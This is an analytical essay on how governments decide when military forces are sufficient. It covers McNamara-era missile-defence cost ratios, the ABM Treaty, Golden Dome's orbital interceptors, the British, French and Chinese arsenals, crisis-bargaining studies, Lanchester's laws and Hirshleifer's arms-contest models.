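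McNamara told Johnson that after a Soviet response, the defence would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense". He was right that the Soviets could restore their deterrent, but his own table doesn't quite support his claim about damage. Even after the Soviet response, a Soviet first strike would kill 25 million fewer people with the larger defence than with none, at a cost of about $800 per life saved, or perhaps $1,600 with the overruns he expected. The defence would still save lives because the Soviets would spend much of their money on making the new missiles hard to destroy, which helps them to retaliate but adds less to a first strike.

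He was more favourable to a light defence costing about $4 billion. He estimated that if China had 25 missiles in the 1970s, this defence could cut American deaths in a Chinese attack from five million to zero. With 75 missiles, deaths would fall from ten million to one million. The defence could also protect some Minuteman silos. In the worst case he considered for 1973, the number surviving a Soviet attack would rise from 120 to 300. Silos are easier to defend than cities in one respect, since the defender needs to save only some of them.

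### The dispute over the ratio

In a briefing for Secretary of State Rusk, the State Department official Jeffrey Kitchen (1966) wrote that the Pentagon now expected American defences to cost about as much as the Soviets would pay to overcome them. Earlier estimates, he wrote, had put the American cost at 2 to 10 times the Soviet cost. Five years before, some estimates had been as high as 100 to 1.

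Part of the change came from greater confidence in Nike-X, especially its long-range interceptor. More importantly, the Pentagon had started to count the effect of accurate American missiles. To restore its deterrent, the Soviet Union would have to buy missiles that could survive an American attack and then get through the defence, and mobile or well-protected missiles are expensive. The new estimate also left out Soviet cruise missiles and the cost of defending against them.

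McNamara's Nike-X memorandum shows how much the answer also depended on an assumption about the number of American deaths the Soviets thought they needed to threaten.

| American deaths the Soviets think will deter | American dollars per Soviet dollar |
|---|---|
| 22 million | 4 |
| 33 million | 2 |
| 44 million | 1 |
| 55 million | 0.8 |
| 66 million | 0.6 |

The cost of the American defence equals the Soviet cost of overcoming it at 44 million deaths, about a fifth of the American population and close to the standard McNamara used for the Soviet Union. If Soviet leaders had been satisfied with threatening half as many, they could have offset each dollar of American spending with 25 cents. The old and new estimates therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. A government can overcome a defence cheaply if it thinks a modest amount of destruction is enough, but not if it wants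 to kill a third of the enemy population.

The United States also had to plan for overcoming a Soviet missile defence, and its spending choices suggest that offence was cheaper. McNamara estimated that a full Soviet defence would cost $20 billion to $25 billion. The United States had spent about $1.2 billion on decoys and other devices for getting through such a defence, and planned to spend $3.2 billion on Poseidon, partly for the same purpose. The comparison understates the cost of offence, because Poseidon used submarines that the Navy already owned.

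Kitchen doubted that an even ratio settled the matter. The Soviets could afford to match the American spending, or they could save money with unprotected missiles, which they would be tempted to fire early in a crisis. He acknowledged that deployment might save millions of lives, that the Soviets might not respond fully, and that it would guard against accidents and small attacks. But the two countries might spend billions and end up as vulnerable as before, more suspicious of each other and with less chance of arms control.

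### The ABM Treaty

McNamara recommended talks with the Soviets on limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems. If each side can overcome the other's defence, both save money by agreeing not to build one. Kitchen thought the chances were slim, because the Soviets had always held that missile defence was purely defensive and that they could not deny it to their people. Premier Alexei Kosygin made much the same argument when he met Johnson and McNamara at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967.

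The Soviets later changed their minds and agreed to limit missile defences. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 banned space-based defences and allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, one for the capital and one for a missile field. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. A hundred interceptors could do little against more than a thousand missiles, so neither side had to worry about needing more warheads to overcome the other's defence.

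The cost-exchange argument gave both governments a reason to sign the ABM Treaty, but probably not the only one. Many American scientists doubted the American system would work at all, and in 1969 it survived in the Senate only on a tied vote. The Soviets also had reason to fear a race in radars and computers, where the Americans were ahead. The United States shut down its one site in 1976, months after it became operational, and left the treaty in 2002, mainly to build defences against small attacks by countries such as North Korea.

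### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much more ambitious defence, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The plan combines tracking satellites and ground-based interceptors with interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. In *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, Scoles calls the orbital part the most audacious. No such constellation exists, though companies are competing to build one.

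Trump first gave Golden Dome's price as $175 billion. According to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026), the Pentagon now says $185 billion and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) says $1.2 trillion. The programme office did not brief the CBO until four months after the CBO published its estimate, so the two figures may well describe different systems. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The institute thought the orbital interceptors alone might cost $6 trillion for a success rate close to 100%.

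Orbital interceptors are an old idea, as the title of Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, suggests. Pentagon analysts examined one version in September 1964. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth constantly, so most are over the wrong place when a missile takes off. The analysts calculated that keeping 10 satellites over the Soviet launch areas would require 270 in orbit, at a cost of $5 billion over five years. With three interceptors on each satellite, only 30 of the 810 interceptors would be in range. If 60% of those worked, they would destroy 18 missiles in a sudden mass launch, at about $280 million each. Attacking the missiles in their silos would have cost $27 million to $38 million each.

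An interceptor has to reach a missile before the missile's engines burn out, so a faster-burning missile requires a larger constellation. Suppose an interceptor averages four kilometres a second and the defender needs a minute to detect a launch and decide to fire. The interceptor has four minutes to reach a liquid-fuelled missile that burns for five minutes, and can cover 960 kilometres in that time. If the missile is solid-fuelled and burns for three minutes, the interceptor has only two minutes and can cover 480 kilometres. Each interceptor then guards a quarter of the area, so the defender needs four times as many.

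Wilkins cites an American Physical Society panel's estimate that stopping a single older missile could take hundreds of interceptors in orbit, and stopping a modern solid-fuelled one at least 1,600. He multiplies the second figure by about 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to get 1.2 million interceptors. That total is too high unless all the missiles take off from the same area at the same time. A constellation that can stop one missile from one field can also stop one from a distant field, because different satellites are over each field. The analysts of 1964, who assumed launch sites spread evenly over a vast region, estimated that a defence would need only 45 interceptors per missile. But an attacker can build its missiles close together and fire them at once, and each extra missile in such a salvo would require roughly another 1,600 interceptors.

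### Has cheaper launch changed the ratio?

Supporters of Golden Dome argue that earlier cost calculations are out of date. Reusable rockets have made it much cheaper to reach orbit, and companies now build satellites by the thousand on production lines. AI may reduce manufacturing costs further. An interceptor that destroys a missile early in flight also destroys every warhead and decoy on board, which deprives the attacker of its cheapest countermeasure.

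In May 2025 the CBO revised its older estimates for orbital defences able to stop one or two North Korean missiles, and found that lower launch prices cut the 20-year cost by 30 to 40%, to between $161 billion and $542 billion. That saving would reduce a ratio of 6 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The rest of the cost is mostly the interceptors themselves, according to analysts interviewed for *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025).

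If a new missile and its silo cost an attacker $100 million and the defender needs 1,600 more interceptors in orbit to stop it, the defender breaks even only if each interceptor costs no more than $62,500, including launch and eventual replacement. At the 1964 study's ratio of 45 interceptors per missile, the break-even price is about $2.2 million. Mass production might conceivably bring the cost down to $2.2 million, but $62,500 is less than the price of many cars.

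In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the project on both grounds. The numbers support their conclusion for a defence against a full Russian attack. Supporters have a better case for a thin defence that could stop an accidental launch or a few North Korean missiles, since a poor country can't easily add hundreds more. McNamara drew a similar distinction in 1966.

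Russia and China called the Golden Dome plan "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025. Russia already had weapons designed to avoid American defences. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and described Russia's new weapons as a reply to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Interceptors that attack ballistic missiles during launch cannot stop a torpedo. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travelled partway around the world in orbit before gliding towards its target, a route that could avoid north-facing radars. Kitchen had warned Rusk about a Soviet weapon of this type in 1966.

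Both countries began this work before Golden Dome existed, and China had also begun rapidly expanding its missile force by then, so none of this can be a response to that plan. It does show that they were willing to pay to get past much smaller American defences.

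## Britain, France and China: small arsenals and their recent growth

Britain, France and China each stopped at a few hundred nuclear weapons while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands. All three knew how to make more, and each faced at least one enemy with many times as many weapons. Their record is the best evidence that a government can decide it has enough weapons even when an enemy has far more. But Britain raised its warhead limit in 2021, France ordered an increase in March 2026, and China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2019.

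### Britain and the Moscow criterion

During the Cold War, British planners judged their nuclear force by whether it could destroy Moscow. This standard, known as the Moscow criterion, assumed that the leaders of such a centralised state would not risk losing their capital. The requirement was fixed but expensive to meet, because the Soviets put their missile defence around Moscow.

In the 1970s Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade that gave its Polaris missiles decoys and tougher warheads. The decoys took up room, so each missile carried two warheads instead of three. Britain could be sure of having only one submarine at sea, with 16 missiles, so the force it could count on after a surprise attack fell from 48 warheads to 32. The United States, by contrast, had reacted to Soviet missile defence, and to fear of a much larger one, by multiplying its warheads.

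In 1978 the diplomat Antony Duff and the defence scientist Ronald Mason advised the British government on what should replace Polaris. They listed several kinds of damage they thought Soviet leaders would find unacceptable. One was the destruction of the main organs of government in and around Moscow. Another was the destruction of Leningrad and about nine other large cities, but not Moscow. These standards were matters of judgment, like McNamara's, but much lower. By the Pentagon's figures, the ten largest Soviet cities held only 8% of the population, about a third of the share McNamara wanted to be able to kill.

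Britain's nuclear stockpile, including bombs for aircraft, reached roughly 500 warheads in the late 1970s, when the Soviets had more than 20,000. Britain retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998. In 2010 the government had a ceiling of 225 warheads and planned to lower it to 180.

In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its warheads to 260. Ministers pointed to improved Russian missile defences, which would be a reason to buy more warheads even if the damage they wanted to threaten had not changed. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) think that Britain has not yet added warheads but probably will. The government has stopped publishing the numbers, so outsiders will find this hard to check. Britain also plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft to join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, but these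 would carry American bombs.

Britain's small arsenal is weaker evidence for sufficiency than it first appears. The United States had promised to defend Britain, and American weapons covered thousands of Soviet targets that Britain could ignore. Britain also had much less money than the United States. It might therefore have kept its force small even if it thought a larger one would be useful.

### France and "strict sufficiency"

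The American alliance explains less in France's case, since Charles de Gaulle wanted a French force partly because he doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. According to the French Defense Ministry's *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, France sizes this force to be able to inflict damage out of all proportion to anything an attacker could hope to gain, and refuses to seek parity with other nuclear powers. An attacker can gain only so much by defeating France, so the damage needed to deter it is also limited.

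France calls this principle "strict sufficiency", and OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw, dates its introduction to after 1989. According to *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, France cut its stockpile from over 540 warheads to about 290. It scrapped its land-based missiles and closed the plants that made nuclear material for weapons. In 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy set a cap of 300 warheads, which his successors kept. France made these cuts while the United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads each.

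About 240 of the French warheads are for submarines and have yields of around 100 kilotons. The other 50 or so are for aircraft and have yields of up to 300 kilotons. Together the warheads total roughly 75 equivalent megatons, less than a fifth of what McNamara wanted to deliver, and France could not deliver all of them after a surprise attack.

On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron ended the long decline in France's arsenal by ordering more warheads, and said that France would no longer reveal how many it had (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, 2026). He cited rivals' improving defences, the emergence of new regional powers, and the risks that nuclear weapons might spread and adversaries might act together. He said that France did not need as many weapons as its rivals and would not join an arms race. He promised to preserve France's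 "assured destructive power" (translated by Flatoff in *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026).

Most of these reasons are consistent with a fixed requirement that has become harder to meet. Better defences would stop more French warheads, and if two adversaries might act together, France may need to keep some warheads in reserve after striking the first.

CSIS adds a reason that fits sufficiency less well. The existing 290 warheads might have been enough to deter, but France now wants to reassure European allies, who are used to American ideas about nuclear protection and expect reassurance to include numbers. The number needed for that depends on what allies find impressive and can't be calculated from a damage curve. CSIS concludes that France still follows strict sufficiency, but as a requirement that changes over time and has no fixed ceiling. That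 may be right, but now that the numbers are secret, outsiders will struggle to tell whether France has changed the requirement or abandoned it.

### China's small force

China is a better test than either European country because it had no nuclear ally after breaking with the Soviet Union around 1960, and it was hostile to both superpowers for much of the 1960s. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that China's leaders have always wanted a reliable ability to strike back. Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large". The next year, Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* uses the term "assured retaliation" for this approach of deterring attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return.

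According to Zhang, Chinese leaders decided in the 1980s that they had enough nuclear weapons, once their missiles could hit Soviet cities. They stopped building them and producing nuclear material for weapons. China did not raise its goal even though the Soviet stockpile was then nearing its peak of about 40,000 warheads, a situation close to the thought experiment in which a rival doubles its forces overnight.

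Poverty could explain why China kept its arsenal small in the 1980s, but it can't explain why the arsenal was still smaller than France's in 2010, when China had the world's second-largest economy. An older estimate by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) put the Chinese stockpile at some 200 warheads.

A serious weakness of China's small force was that, even in 2019, most of its roughly 290 warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. According to Zhang, China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States in the 1980s and tolerated this because the United States was then almost an ally. China's force could therefore become insufficient if its main enemy changed, even if its standard of sufficiency stayed the same.

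### How fast the Chinese arsenal is growing

| | Earlier stockpile | January 2026 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 500 in the late 1970s | about 225 | ceiling raised to 260 |
| France | over 540 in the early 1990s | about 290 | increase ordered, size secret |
| China | about 290 in 2019 | about 620 | over 1,000 by 2030, according to the Pentagon |

The January 2026 figures are SIPRI's. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), an FAS estimate, also gives 620 for China. This is not independent confirmation, because Kristensen and Korda also wrote the SIPRI chapter.

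The Pentagon's latest report says that China's stockpile stayed in the "low 600s" through 2024 and that production had slowed. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but since 2023 its reports have left out an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. It put the stockpile at a little over 200 warheads in 2020, so by its figures the stockpile nearly tripled in four years.

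Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's total only by assuming that China has made up to 160 warheads for its new missile silos. They also cite past exaggerations, such as a 1984 Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, thinks the Pentagon's estimate is more likely to be too low. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate. American forecasts were much too high in the 1980s and 1990s and too low around 2020, so past errors are not a good guide to the figure for 2030.

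China has added launchers faster than warheads. Since 2020 it has built 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles in three desert fields, and it is adding 30 for liquid-fuelled missiles in the mountains. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, more than either Russia or the United States has, according to Kristensen and Korda. The Pentagon thinks China has put missiles in over 100 of the new silos. But China still seems to store nearly all of its warheads separately from its missiles, with perhaps 34 deployed.

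### Raised requirement or abandoned sufficiency?

Zhang argues that China came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011, and that its leaders decided how large the new force would be during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016. They feared that American counterforce weapons could destroy most of their missiles and that missile defences could stop the rest. In Zhang's account, China still wants to be able to deliver only a modest number of warheads, but it needs to own many more so that enough would survive an attack and get past the defences.

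Several facts support him. China does not appear to have put multiple warheads on the missiles in the new silo fields, though it has had the technology for decades. Silos with a single warhead are poor targets for a first strike, and attacking them would use up many American warheads. Aiming two at each of the 320 silos would take 640, over a third of all the warheads the United States deploys. The American stockpile fell from about 5,000 warheads in 2010 to about 3,700, so Chinese leaders can't have been reacting to growth in American numbers.

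Missile defence explains less of China's buildup than fear of a disarming attack does. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each warhead, it could stop at most 11, and China could restore its deterrent by adding a dozen or so warheads. President Trump ordered Golden Dome only in 2025, well after China had dug the silos. Chinese planners may have expected a much larger American defence, as McNamara once expected a much larger Soviet one.

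Others think China wants the standing of a great power, and that its leaders believe Washington will treat a country with a large arsenal as an equal. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes experts as divided between those who see a response to military threats and those who see revisionist aims. If status were the main motive, China would keep building until it was close to the American total, which would require a stockpile about six times its present size. SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 warheads in 2025, and Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the expansion will lead to parity. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. Still, a government could get some of the prestige it wants with an arsenal well short of parity.

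China might also want a larger arsenal so that the United States could not use nuclear threats to stop a conventional attack on Taiwan. This motive is more aggressive than self-defence but may not require a larger force, because an arsenal that could reliably retaliate against American cities would serve either purpose. Outsiders therefore cannot infer peaceful intentions from a limited arsenal.

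According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon's report said that China was also developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons for limited nuclear strikes on military targets. Precise regional missiles such as the DF-26 could carry them. This would be a departure from sufficiency, because a force for hitting American bases and ships has to grow as their number grows. But Kristensen and colleagues assign roughly 100 warheads to all of China's regional missiles, so such weapons can explain only a small part of the arsenal.

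Bureaucratic momentum probably mattered less at the start. China's missile force became a full military service at the end of 2015, just as the country's leaders were deciding the scale of the buildup, and new services usually want more weapons. But President Xi Jinping removed the force's two top officers in 2023, and American intelligence reported corruption so bad that some silo lids did not work. Officers he could dismiss so easily are unlikely to have forced the programme on him. Contractors may have made the buildup larger or more wasteful, and the missile factories China has expanded since 2020 could make it harder to stop.

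The evidence favours a raised saturation point as the explanation for most of the growth so far. That judgment could change if China put three warheads in each of the 320 silos. This would add 640 more warheads than one per silo would require, and make each silo a more attractive target. A government worried only about surviving an attack would have better uses for the money, such as mobile launchers and quieter submarines.

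### After New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each until it expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there were no talks. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

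In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Agreeing on that need does not limit how many warheads any country can have.

The United States could expand quickly. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), the FAS estimate, gives these figures:

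| American warheads | Number |
|---|---|
| On land-based missiles | 400 |
| On submarine missiles | about 970 |
| At bomber bases in the United States | 300 |
| Tactical bombs in Europe | about 100 |
| In reserve | about 1,930 |

The total stockpile was the same as in the previous year's estimate. The United States could in principle double its deployed force without making new warheads, by returning reserve warheads to missiles and bombers. It is also developing a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines. Kristensen and Korda say this could lead to the first significant increase in the American stockpile since 1996, depending on which warhead the government chooses.

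How many warheads a government decides to have depends partly on what it wants them to do. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, August 2026) discusses a strategy of limited nuclear war. Such a strategy calls for a greater variety of weapons and ties the number needed to military targets, which a rival can add more easily than cities.

### Do two rivals require twice the force?

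In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress to study American strategic forces concluded that the United States had to be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. It thought the force should account for the growing number of Chinese targets and recommended preparing to load reserve warheads onto existing missiles. Supporters fear that after a war with one rival, the United States might have too few weapons left to deter the other. They also fear that the two might attack together, or that one might take advantage of a war the other had started.

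The scholars Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter replied in Foreign Affairs the same year that the existing U.S. arsenal could deter both Russia and China. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had also said that the United States did not need to outnumber the two combined. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, warns against overreacting to China's buildup and wants nuclear modernization to focus on survivability. A submarine that no one can find deters every country within range of its missiles, because neither rival can be sure that the missiles would be used only against the other.

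The 2001 figures from McKinzie and colleagues help show how many more warheads a second rival requires. Threatening a quarter of the population in both Russia and China would take 419 delivered warheads of 475 kilotons, 368 of them for China. American submarines carry about 970 warheads, though not all of these are at sea and many have much smaller yields. The United States would need far fewer if it accepted a lower standard, as Britain and France did against the Soviet Union.

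The warhead requirement is very different for counterforce. The United States would need 640 warheads for China's new silos, in addition to those it already aims at Russia, and two more for each further silo. Both sides of the debate can calculate correctly and still disagree, because they want the weapons for different purposes.

The fear of running out of warheads after a first war is a better argument for a larger force, even if that force is only for retaliation. But it justifies a reserve at sea of perhaps a few hundred warheads, which the United States may already have, and not an arsenal that matches the combined total of two rivals.

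### Does superiority win crises?

Even if extra warheads add little destruction, they might help a government get its way in a dispute. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig tested this idea in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied about 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which nuclear powers faced each other. Counting each pair of opponents once from each side gave him 52 observations. The side with more warheads achieved its basic goals about 54% of the time, compared with about 15% for the side with fewer.

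Kroenig explains this by treating a crisis as a contest in taking risks, in which each side can raise the chance of nuclear war until the other gives in. A country with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in such a war, perhaps because it could destroy some of the enemy's weapons first, so it can accept a greater risk. If he is right, weapons on the flat part of the damage curve could still be worth buying.

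Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They studied more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change its behaviour or give something up. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for states without them. Having a larger arsenal than the target did not help either. They think nuclear weapons are good for defending what a country already has but poor tools for taking something new, because few people would believe a threat to use them for that.

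The two studies partly address different questions. In all of Kroenig's cases both sides had nuclear weapons, whereas most of the targets in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study had none. Kroenig also counts a country as successful if it defends its position, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands that the target meets. Nuclear superiority might therefore help a country defend its position without helping it extract concessions.

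Both studies also miss any cases in which a country feared a nuclear power enough to give in before receiving a formal threat. The threats they do record may be the harder cases, which would make nuclear weapons look less useful than they are.

Kroenig's sample is small, and counting each pair twice makes it look larger than it is. If three of the superior side's wins were really compromises, its success rate would fall from 54% to 42%. Nuclear superiority is also hard to separate from other advantages. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had many more warheads, but it also had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean. The Soviets removed their missiles from Cuba, and President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American ones from Turkey.

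China's experience is just as hard to judge. During the 1969 border conflict, when China had very few weapons that could reach Soviet cities, the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack Chinese nuclear sites. China agreed to resume border talks that autumn, which looks like a success for Soviet pressure, but it did not give up its territorial claims.

Sechser and Fuhrmann have the better evidence on whether nuclear weapons can extract concessions, but their sample contains too few confrontations between nuclear powers to rule out Kroenig's narrower claim that superiority helps in a crisis. Even if it does, a government that bought warheads for this purpose would have no fixed number at which to stop.

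## Armies, fleets and bombing: forces measured against the enemy's

Generals and admirals usually need forces that can beat the enemy's, so their requirements are relative. Extra soldiers, ships and bombs still bring diminishing returns, but the enemy can change the point at which those returns drop off.

### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian, M. Osipov, independently wrote equations for how two forces wear each other down. In the best-known version, every soldier can aim at the enemy, so each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. If *A* and *B* are the numbers on each side and all soldiers are equally effective, then:

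d*A*/d*t* = −*kB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*kA*

Multiplying the first equation by *A* and the second by *B* makes the right-hand sides equal, so *A*² − *B*² stays constant during the fight. If a force of 100 fights a force of 80, this difference is 100² − 80² = 3,600. When the last of the 80 falls, √3,600 = 60 of the 100 are left, so the winner has lost 40.

A linear law applies instead when soldiers fight one-on-one duels or artillery fires blindly into an area. If the soldiers are equally effective, the two sides lose them one for one, so *A* − *B* stays constant. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes both laws and a mixed case in which the attacker fires into an area and the defender can aim.

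| Force sent against 80 | Losses, square law | Losses, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 80 |
| 120 | 31 | 80 |
| 200 | 17 | 80 |

Under the square law, a larger force loses fewer soldiers because it finishes the enemy sooner. Against an enemy of 80, increasing a force from 100 to 120 soldiers saves about nine lives, or nearly one for every two soldiers added. Increasing it from 120 to 200 saves about 14 more, or about one for every six added. Returns diminish, but only while the enemy stays at 80. If the enemy doubles to 160, the force of 200 loses 80 soldiers instead of 17, and its commander has good reason to want more.

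The evidence for the square law is much weaker than its fame suggests. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reviews tests on two battles of the Second World War. For Iwo Jima, where the Americans recorded their strength for 36 days, the square law accounts for 99% of the variation in the data, but a logarithmic law accounts for 94% and the linear law for 90%. Almost any smooth curve will fit the numbers of an army that shrinks steadily, so the Iwo Jima data do little to show which law is right. At Kursk, where the records cover two weeks of fighting, the basic laws fail, and the rate at which each side inflicted losses changed during the battle.

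In statistics from many land battles, attackers' casualties rise in proportion to the ratio of attackers to defenders raised to the power 0.685, according to *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel*. Doubling the attackers against the same defenders would therefore raise attackers' casualties by about 60%, whereas the square law predicts a fall. One likely reason is that a larger attacking force gives the defenders more targets. Commanders may also send their biggest forces against the hardest positions. Doubling the force would still lower each attacker's risk by about a fifth.

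### Why two rich rivals may never have enough

Economists usually skip the details of the battle and use a contest success function, which gives each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, from what the two sides invest. If one side spends *x* on arms and the other spends *y*, the first side's chance is:

*p* = *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. A side that outspends its rival two to one wins 59% of the time if *m* is 0.5, 67% if *m* is 1, and 94% if *m* is 4. In Lanchester's equations, the extreme case, the stronger side always wins.

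Suppose two equal countries each have resources *R*, which they can use for arms or for production, and the contest decides how they divide everything they produce. If each spends *x* on arms, their joint output is 2(*R* − *x*). One more unit of arms raises a country's share by *m*/(4*x*). It also reduces joint output by one unit, of which the country would have received half. The country stops adding arms when the gain equals the cost:

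(*m*/4*x*) × 2(*R* − *x*) = 1/2

This simplifies to *x* = *m*(*R* − *x*), so each country spends a share *m*/(1 + *m*) of its resources on arms. When *m* is 1, the share is half. If both countries become ten times richer, each unit of arms changes the odds only a tenth as much, but the prize is ten times larger. The two effects cancel, so both countries still spend half.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer used the same contest function in *The Paradox of Power* (1991). His model allows the two countries' work to be complementary, so that each produces more when the other does. A walk-through of the model, also called *The Paradox of Power*, explains that production has constant returns to scale, so doubling both countries' productive effort doubles the output. That is enough to give equal rivals the same share, *m*/(1 + *m*), however complementary their work is.

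The result depends on the prize growing with the economy. If the countries were fighting over something with a fixed value *V*, such as a single oil field, each would spend *mV*/4 no matter how rich it became. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), Hirshleifer complained that most research on such contests took the prize as given. He thought a fuller model would normally make the prize's value depend on how the contestants used their resources.

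The same paper points out that success may depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than the ratio. If the ratio matters, a country with one rifle takes everything from a country with none, so mutual disarmament can't last. One rifle hardly matters if success depends on the difference, and two poor countries might both stay unarmed. But the difference version is much worse for rich countries because, in its usual form, one more unit of arms changes the odds between equal rivals by the same amount however large their arsenals are. Once they start arming, they therefore put all further growth into weapons.

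Real governments usually spend a few per cent of national income on their armed forces, far less than half. The simplest explanation is that a war puts only part of a country's output at risk. If a tenth of output is at stake and *m* is 1, the same calculation gives an arms share of 5%. That figure is believable, but the share is still constant, so a country that doubles its income doubles its arms spending and never reaches saturation.

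When *m* is 1 and everything is at stake, arming wastes half of what each country would have had if both had disarmed. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue more generally that the costs of conflict considerably exceed the losses economists usually attribute to market distortions.

### When one side comes to dominate

Hirshleifer found that the poorer of two rivals often catches up with the richer, because it has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. He called this the paradox of power, since one would expect the richer rival to pull further ahead.

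Suppose one country has resources of 200 and the other has 100, their outputs add together, and *m* is 1. Both face the same trade-off between a bigger share of the combined output and a bigger combined output, so each spends 75 on arms. That is three-quarters of the poorer country's resources but only three-eighths of the richer one's. They then split the remaining output of 150 equally, although the richer country started with twice as much.

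The poorer country can match the richer one's military effort until *m* reaches 2, when it has nothing left to divert from production. Above that, the richer country wins the larger share, but in this example its lead in income exceeds the original two to one only when *m* is above roughly 4.3. This fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the rich side gains on the poor side only when conflict is decisive enough.

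One side can dominate more easily when the winner takes land, people or factories that it can use in the next round. Suppose both sides always spend the same fraction of their resources on arms, and each round divides all the resources between them. A resource ratio of *r* to 1 then becomes *r*^*m* to 1. If *m* is 0.5, a lead of 4 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1 and then to 1.4 to 1. If *m* is 2, a lead of 1.1 to 1 grows to 21 to 1 after five rounds.

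In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer gave two conditions for a rivalry of this kind to last. Returns to fighting must diminish strongly (a low *m*), and both sides' incomes must stay above what they need to survive. If either condition fails, the rivalry may give way to a hierarchy with one side on top, or to disorder. Papazyan (2026) is gloomier about groups within a society. In that model, groups accumulate power as an asset, and in large societies unchecked competition generally leaves it in the hands of a few.

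Nobody has reliably measured *m* for a war that has not happened. Mountains, fortifications and long supply lines presumably lower it, since they help a weaker side survive. A government that can't tell whether *m* is above or below the threshold in its own rivalry has reason to fear even a small deficit in forces.

### Battleships before 1914 and in 1922

Britain sized its battle fleet against foreign navies, so the naval race before the First World War had no obvious stopping point. From 1889 Britain aimed to match the next two largest navies combined. By 1912 it had settled on a 60% lead over Germany in dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, proposed that both countries pause building for a year, but Germany declined.

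The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the next naval race by allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The signatories also scrapped ships and agreed to a ten-year pause in building new ones, with some exceptions. Such a deal is possible when countries judge how large a navy they need by the size of each other's fleets, because they can shrink their fleets in proportion, keep the same ratio and save money.

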